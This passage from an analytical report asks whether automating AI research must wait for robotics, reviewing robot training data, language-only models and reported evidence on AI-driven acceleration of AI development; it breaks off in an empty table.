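All these experiments measure prediction error or success at fairly short tasks, not whether a robot could run an unfamiliar household for weeks. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and found that few demonstrations test it.

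### Filming people instead of robots

Several companies now pay people to wear cameras or hold instrumented grippers while doing ordinary work, rather than wait for robots to produce most of the training data. Paxton (2026) points out in *Ep#102* that such recordings are cheap, cover a wide range of tasks and capture real physics.

The amounts have grown quickly. Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, a Romanian report based on one by CNN, describes how the company micro1 pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film themselves cooking, cleaning and gardening for at least ten hours a week. The company receives more than 160,000 hours of footage a month, over half of Bessemer's estimate for all the world's usable robot data.

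Other collections have reached a million hours. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours. Unidata, a company that collects and labels data, says Build AI has that much footage of factory work. Nvidia also has a million hours and has released a tenth of them, according to O'Shei. Nearly all the sizes below are the companies' own figures.

| Collection | Date | Hours | How people recorded it |
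|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 2,000 | Robots |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Mainly wearable devices |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices |
| Build AI, Egocentric-1M | April 2026 | 1 million | Cameras on factory workers |
| Xiaomi | July 2026 | Over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |
| Xiaomi | July 2026 | 7,200 | Robots |
| Dyna Robotics | August 2026 | Over 1 million | First-person cameras |
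| Nvidia, Human-1M | November 2026 | 1 million | First-person cameras with head and hand tracking |

Human recordings are useful only if what the model learns carries over to a robot. Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at a table to the training data. The robot could then learn to fold a shirt from a single new demonstration, with a success rate of up to 88%. Generalist says GEN-1, which learned from people wearing the company's devices, needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. It reports a 99% success rate, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models without the earlier training. Dyna Robotics says more human video raised success at precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. Each company chose its own tasks and ran its own tests, and Generalist acknowledges that success rates on some other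 tasks were below 99%.

Human video shows a robot how a hand closes on a mug, but not how hard the hand squeezes or how much force that particular robot's wrist can apply. Li describes a model called LAPA that learned only from video. It followed instructions and dealt with unfamiliar objects better than a leading model trained on robot actions, but it failed more often at grasping. Pertsch says human data "is not a silver bullet" and expects precise control to require a large amount of real robot data.

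Robotics now has some data. Recordings of people moving around and handling things have become fairly cheap, but recordings of force, touch and the behaviour of particular robots remain scarce. Pertsch thinks the scarce recordings will become much cheaper once robots do paid work, because a robot whose work in a warehouse covers its expenses can collect data at little extra cost.

### Practice in simulation and in generated video

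A computer can run thousands of copies of a robot simulation at once, faster than real time, and reset them all together. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as language models, first learning to imitate recordings and then improving by trial and error. He calls robot learning "science rich and data poor" and is confident that the trial and error will happen in conventional simulations built from real scenes.

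The difficulty is making the simulation accurate enough. Fairly simple physics is enough for a robot to learn to walk across a simulated floor, but a wet glass or a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate. Mediafax reports that simulation works less well when robots have to handle objects such as glasses, clothes and kitchen tools. If a simulated glass is slightly easier to hold than a real one, a robot trained on it will drop real glasses even after a thousand years of simulated practice.

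World models can also generate training data. Li describes DreamGen, a system that started from one teleoperated demonstration of a humanoid picking something up and putting it down. A world model generated videos of the robot working with other objects and in other rooms, and the robot learned 22 new behaviours from them. The method produced more than 300 times as much data as people had recorded, and the robot's success rose with the logarithm of the number of generated videos.

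Generated video is least accurate when objects touch or soft materials move, which is also where robots most need help. Objects sometimes pass through each other, and cloth forms folds that real fabric doesn't. Li predicts that the first reliable handling of soft objects will come from world models that compute each moment from the previous one and the robot's action, not from larger models that generate a whole clip at once.

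Both methods replace people's time with computation, which would make robotics more like language modelling. They also make it harder to compare how much compute models take. Epoch AI puts GR00T-N1.5, an Nvidia robot model, at $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but this leaves out the compute used to make its training data. The largest of the Cosmos world models, which provided training data for an earlier GR00T, took about five times as much compute as Epoch AI's figure.

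### How little compute robot models use

The price of computation is not the main thing holding robotics back. Epoch AI found that, in August 2025, the largest models for handling objects used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields, so training them does not strain company budgets.

That estimate comes from 26 models that researchers had tested on real robots. Epoch AI fitted one trend to the largest of them and another to the largest AI models of any kind, and found a gap in compute of about 100 times. The gap looks smaller than it would if Epoch AI counted only robotics training, because the estimate includes the compute behind any language or vision model that the robot model builds on. The largest amount of compute used specifically for robotics was only about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The gap is uncertain, since Epoch AI had to leave out many models, including Google's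 Gemini Robotics. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range for robot models, the gap would be closer to 20 times.

Some of the companies with small robot models also train very large language models, so they could have used more compute if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of data, and perhaps the limits of robot hardware, held them back. If so, progress could be quick once the data exists, because the companies already have the chips.

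That may have started to happen. Vedder says GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first public model of its kind to include both first-person human recordings and teleoperation data in its main training. He says it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

Robotics therefore costs more to scale than text in data but, so far, not in compute. Whether video costs more to scale than text depends on how many frames a model needs.

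### How long robot data would take to catch up

If robot data has to grow by a factor $G$ and doubles every $T$ years, it will take

$$T \log_2 G$$

years to get there. One way to choose $G$ is to aim for as many tokens as a large language model's training text. The largest collections now hold about a million hours, or 1.1 trillion tokens at 300 a second. Reaching 30 trillion tokens would take about 30 times as much. This treats a token of video as equal to a token of text, which is crude. Mediafax cites experts who think robots will need billions of hours, and even one billion would be 1,000 times today's largest collections.

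For $T$, Generalist's data grew from 270,000 hours to 500,000 in five months, a doubling time of about half a year. Text datasets for language models have grown at about the same rate since the early 2010s, according to Construction Physics. But Generalist was already collecting 10,000 hours a week at the start of those five months, and at that pace it would have reached about 490,000 hours. If the pace stayed the same, the next doubling would take about a year. Cotra suggested the same doubling time for the production of humanoid robots, which would matter if the data had to come from robots.

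| | Doubles every half year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as much data | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 1,000 times as much data | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |

If growth is counted from the end of 2026, robot data would catch up between mid-2029 and the end of 2036. Catching up would take longer if human recordings proved a poor substitute. Growing from Scale AI's 100,000 hours to a billion hours would take 6.6 years at the faster rate and 13.3 years at the slower one.

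The answer depends more on how long the growth can last than on exactly how much data robots need. If the estimate of $G$ is ten times too low, that adds only 3.3 doublings. But the last doubling on the way to a billion hours means collecting 500 million hours. At micro1's rate of about 40 hours a month per person, about a million people would need a year to collect that much. That isn't impossible, especially if robots at work or people with camera glasses supply much of the data, but growth could easily slow before then.

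Even with enough data, robots would still need better hands and motors. But estimates based on existing scaling laws may overstate the wait. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable general model might control robots itself or greatly improve how people train them, without following those laws. Anthropic reports that on a good run, a chat model with no robotics training can already write its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze.

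Recursive self-improvement would have to wait until these dates only if AI research depends on solving robotics first, so none of them is a forecast of when it will begin.

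## What language-trained systems can do without sight or a body

Most leading AI models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, now take images such as charts and screenshots as well as text, which makes it hard to tell how much of their ability comes from language and how much from sight. If the grounding reading is right that original research depends on having learned from the physical world, a model that has never processed an image should be noticeably worse at the skills research requires.

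### Language-only models as a natural experiment

Until late 2026, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, still had language-only models comparable to the best. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists text as the model's only input. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has built-in vision, and began phasing out V4-Pro. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 added vision in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

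DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a preview of V4-Pro with three multimodal models that were among the best at the time. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | What it covers | V4-Pro (language-only) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro | Fixing real software | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Working at a command line | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
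| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 89.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Apex | Harder competition mathematics | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |

V4-Pro is behind the best multimodal model on every row, but it beats at least one of the three on all but the last. It also has a higher rating than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind the leaders.

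GLM-5.3 came about as close a few months later. The most relevant result is on PostTrainBench, a small-scale version of AI research in which an AI agent trains a language model to do better on tests. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 39.8, compared with 41.8 for the best model in the comparison. GLM-5.3 was further behind on Terminal Bench 3.0, a harder set of command-line tasks, where it scored 28.3 and the multimodal models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7 and 34.6, according to Interfaze.

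The companies produced most of these figures themselves and chose which tests to report. Vals AI's independent evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, ranks the August release of V4-Pro 27th of 36 models on its overall index.

Both companies also made large improvements without adding vision. DeepSeek's August version has the same structure as the preview, but the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 12.8% to 62.7%, according to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to later training. If a lack of sight limits how well these models can code, the earlier versions weren't yet close to that limit.

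The remaining gap doesn't measure what sight contributes, because the models differ in many other ways. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, its initial training took about $10^{25}$ FLOP, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the American companies used as much compute for their newer models as Grok 4 used, the extra compute could easily account for a few months' lead.

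Differences in data could also mislead in the other direction, because a language-only model may have trained on text that multimodal models wrote and so indirectly picked up some of what those models learned from images. DeepSeek's switch to vision doesn't settle the matter either. V4.1-Flash does better than V4-Pro on DeepSeek's benchmarks with about a third as many parameters, but it also has a new architecture, new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. An October update scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. It's unclear how much vision contributed to that score, if at all.

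V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 show that a model can reach a high level in code and mathematics without sight. They can't show whether the same is true of choosing research problems, because none of these tests measures that skill well.

### Adding images and video to the training data

A controlled experiment can avoid the confounding by changing only the training data. Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun, did this in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). They trained their models from scratch so that none inherited abilities from an existing language model. Each model had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them per token.

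One model trained on 520 billion tokens of text. The others trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included video labelled with actions. The researchers measured each model's *perplexity*, which is lower for models that better predict the next token of text they haven't seen.

The model trained on text and video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did. The model trained on captioned images did worst. The researchers suspect that the captions caused this, rather than the images, because captions are written differently from ordinary prose. On a second collection of text, which was less like the training data, all the multimodal models did slightly worse than the text-only model.

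These results suggest that a model can learn language while also training on video, but they don't suggest that video teaches it to reason. The multimodal models also processed twice as many tokens, so they used about twice as much compute for roughly the same performance. A company with a fixed budget would want to know whether another 520 billion tokens of text would have helped more. Tong and his co-authors would reply that even a small benefit from video is worth having, because good text is running out and video isn't.

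The models were also tiny by current standards. The same rule of thumb gives about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP of training compute for a multimodal model, roughly 1/50,000 of Grok 4's. Some benefit to reasoning might appear only in much larger models.

Adding sight to a finished language model can make its reasoning worse. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on raw video and then on questions and answers about images. They trained another copy only on the questions and answers. The copy trained on video scored 2.9 percentage points higher on average on video tests and 5.1 points higher on image tests, including tests of reading charts and documents.

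But training on the questions about images made the model much worse at mathematics. Compared with the original Qwen3-1.7B, its score fell by 23.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 17.7 points on the harder MATH500. Its general knowledge and common sense were largely unaffected. The likely reason is that this stage of training contained no text-only examples, and earlier projects have reduced the loss by mixing some in. So adding sight in this way can weaken a model's mathematics, but the result is not evidence that sight and reasoning conflict.

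*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence that images can improve reasoning. It compares models given further training on pictures of document pages with models given further training on text extracted from the same pages. The models trained on pictures did better on scientific reasoning tests that contained only text.

The researchers think this is because extracting the text loses information. For example, an equation that is clear on the page can turn into a string of symbols in the wrong order, and a diagram may disappear. That is a good reason to let an AI researcher look at papers rather than transcripts of them. But the images were pages of writing, so sight helped the model by making it better at reading, and the experiment doesn't support the idea that a researcher has to learn from falling cups and moving cars.

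### Where learning from video helps

Video training seems to be more useful for visual problems. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with a model trained to generate video. They attached a small trainable component to each and gave both the same problems, as text for the language model and as images for the video model. The problems included pattern puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, visual games, route planning and *cellular automata*, grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours.

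The video model needed fewer examples to learn than the language model. This supports LeCun's side more than a test of recognising objects would, because experience of ordinary video helped even with an abstract system, a cellular automaton. But the format also favoured the video model. Two cells that are vertically adjacent in a picture of the grid can be dozens of tokens apart when the grid is written as lines of text, and the language model has to work out that they are neighbours.

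Little AI research requires sight. Even when a paper includes a diagram of a network, the code that defines the network specifies the same connections as text, which a language model can read.

It is also hard to tell how well current models understand video, because some of the standard tests contain questions that a model can answer without watching anything. If a question asks why a man is opening an umbrella, and one of the possible answers is that it has started to rain, a language model can guess correctly from the words. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) checks for this by giving 17 leading models the questions and possible answers from three video benchmarks, but no video. Some of these models can't process images, so any score they get above chance must come from language.

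A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model has understood the video. A low score is more informative, but it may only mean that the model received too few frames to see what happened. Neither is strong evidence of whether a model can plan an experiment. Physical skill is still the clearest weakness, as today's slow robots show.

### Learning unfamiliar games by trial

A supporter of the grounding reading could object that exams and coding tests reward knowledge that people have already written down. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark that is harder to pass with such knowledge. It puts a player into an abstract, turn-based game on a screen, without instructions. Like a toddler with a light switch, the player has to try the controls and see what changes, then work out the rules and the goal and plan how to win.

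The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions for each level as the human baseline, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a more demanding standard than an average of everyone who tried. People solved all the games.

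When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on comparable terms, using ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% in another setup that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% score with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup.

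With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the other, which suggests that memory was a large part of the problem. OpenAI had reported a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Once Sol could retain its reasoning, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Changing the surrounding software fixed much of the problem, although the earlier score alone might have suggested that Sol couldn't understand cause and effect.

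Astra wrote down each game's rules, its own position and its plans in a compact notation it made up. One note reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to solve mazes and predict where guards would go, then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize calls these notes "symbolic world models". They serve the same purpose as LeCun's world models, but Astra wrote them in symbols during the game instead of learning them from video. An AI researcher does something similar when developing a theory of why a training run failed.

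Astra also learned efficiently once it could keep its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. Astra needed less practice than people in these games, although LeCun argues that people need much less than machines. Astra had already been through an enormous amount of training, but the people also had decades of experience.

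There are two reasons not to treat this as proof that a system can do without a body. The first is that Astra takes images, so it isn't a language-only model. Someone could argue that it learned to explore from the human and robot recordings that Vedder says were in its training data. A language-only model could take the same test if a program wrote out each coloured grid as numbers, and a high score from such a model would be much stronger evidence.

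The games are also much simpler than research. ARC Prize notes that the games always respond to the same action in the same way and have a fixed goal. In research, a training run can give a different result when repeated with a different random starting point, and a researcher has to decide which goal is worth pursuing. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

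ARC-AGI-3 weakens the claim that learning cause and effect requires contact with the physical world. Astra learned how each game worked by acting in it and observing the results, and the games were entirely software.

### Language models as the basis for robots

Developers mostly build systems that can reason and then teach them to act. If intelligence had to start with a body, they might be expected to work in the opposite order. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games. The agent receives the images on the screen and controls the game through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Hassabis is a co-author.

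SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a model that had already learned language and reasoning. Training on gameplay taught SIMA 2 to turn plans into key presses. An agent like this can follow an instruction such as "find somewhere safe to spend the night" by using what Gemini learned to decide that a cave or a house would be safe, and then walking there. The earlier version of SIMA could follow only simple commands.

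Vision-language-action models divide the work in a similar way. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on robot data. The original model already contains the information that dirty cups belong in the sink, so developers need much less robot data, which is expensive. They still need it to train physical skills, such as gripping a wet cup and moving it to the sink.

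Tong and colleagues found the same direction of transfer. They trained models on mixes of text and images, using from zero to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text consistently made the models better at generating images, while adding images made little difference to their language ability. They acknowledge that this is partly because the image tests begin with a written request, which gives an advantage to models that understand the request better.

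Their navigation experiment avoids some of that problem. The model received four images from a robot's camera and a movement, and had to predict what the camera would show next. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of another kind of data did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Ordinary video helped most, but even plain text helped. In another test, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought almost no further improvement.

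Language helps systems that act, but there is much less evidence that acting makes a system better at language or reasoning. This is some evidence against the grounding reading, though the difference could be partly because developers had far more text than robot data. Nobody has trained an acting system on close to as much data as a large language model and then tested whether it does better research.

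### An experiment that could settle the question

A large company could test the grounding reading much more directly by training three models of the same design from scratch. The first would train on 33 trillion tokens of text and code, as V4-Pro did. The second would train on the same tokens plus 33 trillion tokens of video. The third would train on the first model's tokens plus another 33 trillion tokens of text and code, so that it used as much compute as the second. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning on writing code and running experiments.

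If the models were the size of V4-Pro, their initial training would take about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in total, a tenth of Grok 4's compute. The internet has more than enough video. A fourth model could train on recordings of people and robots handling things, to separate the value of acting from that of watching. But the largest such collections contain only about a trillion tokens, so training that model would mean waiting for larger ones or using much less data.

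The final test would have to measure research ability instead of exam performance. Researchers could give each model the same unsolved problem in AI training and the same compute for experiments, then measure how much it improved a small language model. They would need many problems, because one lucky idea could decide the result on just one. They would also need to repeat the comparison with smaller models to find out whether any gap grew with scale.

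If the video model chose better experiments than the third model, and its lead grew with size, that would be the evidence the grounding reading now lacks. If the two did equally well and both kept improving with size, it would be hard to argue that AI research has to wait for video. If the third model did better, a company trying to automate AI research should use its compute to train on more text and code until the supply runs out.

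## What the automation of AI research has shown so far

AI companies have handed a growing part of their research to models that learned mostly from text and code, although no robot can yet run an unfamiliar household. This is a less controlled test of whether AI research depends on robotics. If it does, the companies should be running into tasks that require vision or physical manipulation. Most of the figures on how much research they have automated come from the companies themselves, and few outsiders have seen the data.

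### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80% of merged code, counts only code that became part of the company's software, not abandoned drafts. But it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research. He finds that, if each line of code is as good and concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried.

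Eight times as much code would only double research output if output rose with the cube root of the amount of code while the rest of a researcher's work stayed the same. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold and output would rise by only about 60%. AI can easily write a long program where a person would have written a short one, so the estimate depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about quality. He adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

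Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research AI directs. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. Those ratings may overstate Claude's role, but that wouldn't explain the rise unless the overstatement grew between February and August.

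The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this as one of several methods that give similar dates. Todd assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first 25%, but companies probably hand over the easiest work first.

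OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

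None of this shows how much sooner better models will arrive. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without progressing faster if that quarter had not been delaying the rest.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

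Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They compared how quickly Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025. Since then, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The data include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

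More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The investigators didn't all agree, and most hadn't expected a large acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

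Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index may exaggerate progress on messier work, because it covers tasks that a program or a language model can mark. Choosing a research question is an example of messier work. The comparison also treats a point gained by a strong model as equal to a point gained by a weak one, though nobody knows whether the two represent the same amount of progress.

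The baseline could also be wrong. Including models from all developers lowered the acceleration to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the baseline understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

### Whether Anthropic's own estimates agree

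Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with the model in September. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5, which is consistent with METR's figure of 1.9. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at about 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

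| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| The investigators' overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

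The data changed between the estimates in the first three rows, so the rows don't form a time series showing that research sped up from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks. But the models added to the data were also the newest, so they would reflect any real acceleration that had just begun.

METR had also contributed a preliminary evaluation to the Opus 5.5 card, examining whether AI had already "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research and whether Opus 5.5 would do so (METR, 2026). The evaluators had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The later assessment deserves more weight because its evaluators had much better access to Anthropic's data.

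Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of research speed, so small differences around a factor of 2 matter. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place before AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

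The evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

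### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

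That is a reasonable concern, but withholding evidence leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges this and adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of 1.9 is easier to assess than the reasons for it, because the method and the interval are public. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of what might slow research, which would have been especially useful for judging whether robotics matters.

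### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which is a substantial effect but less than a doubling.

The investigators are confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, but they think causes other than AI probably played a large role in starting it in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data or a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says these can't explain why it lasted.

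AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models were a change in how people built AI, but they already existed before October 2025, so they don't obviously explain why Anthropic's progress sped up after that.

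Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae says METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

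Even if the answers were right, they wouldn't conflict with METR's estimate, because by the bottleneck formula, making a little over half of the work 12 times faster only doubles the overall pace.

Other surveys report smaller gains. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. An employee who finishes three times as many analyses may not produce three times the value, because they would have done the most useful ones anyway. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt even these figures.

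An earlier review by METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

### What time horizons can still measure

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

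Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. Progress is clearly fast over the whole period, but one new model isn't enough to tell whether it has recently sped up.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to find its limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks these results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

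Some critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer marks all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group, to know how long the tasks take. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

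His criticism seems too harsh for AI research, much of which consists of coding and running experiments alone at a computer. A model that can do 12 hours of such work is useful even if it would be very bad at working with others. But the criticism applies well to the parts of research that involve agreeing on a goal or deciding whether a result is valuable.

### Why research agents fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the less structured parts of AI research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude.

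The agents could do the engineering, which suggests that they fell short in deciding what to test or in interpreting the results. But two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. In a stronger test, experts would judge a mix of papers by agents and by people without knowing which were which.

Agents have done better when a program can grade the result, as in PostTrainBench and A-Evolve-Training, where they raised language models' test scores. The researchers had chosen the tests, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth improving.

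The contrast fits what the AI researchers told Owen in 2024, and it fits Anthropic's and Lambert's doubts about AI's research judgement.

Agents are also not yet reliable enough to work alone. OpenAI staff had to intervene even in many tasks that ended successfully, and Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 20 steps, someone has to check all 20 unless the mistake is easy to detect. Speeding up the agent then mostly increases the amount of work waiting for review.

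A shortage of compute also limits research, because even an agent with excellent judgement has to wait for experiments to finish. Erdil expects this to be a serious obstacle. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and saw no evidence that any of them would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its investigators changed their minds several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in the conclusion.

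| Cause | Example | Would sight or a body help? |
|---|---|---|
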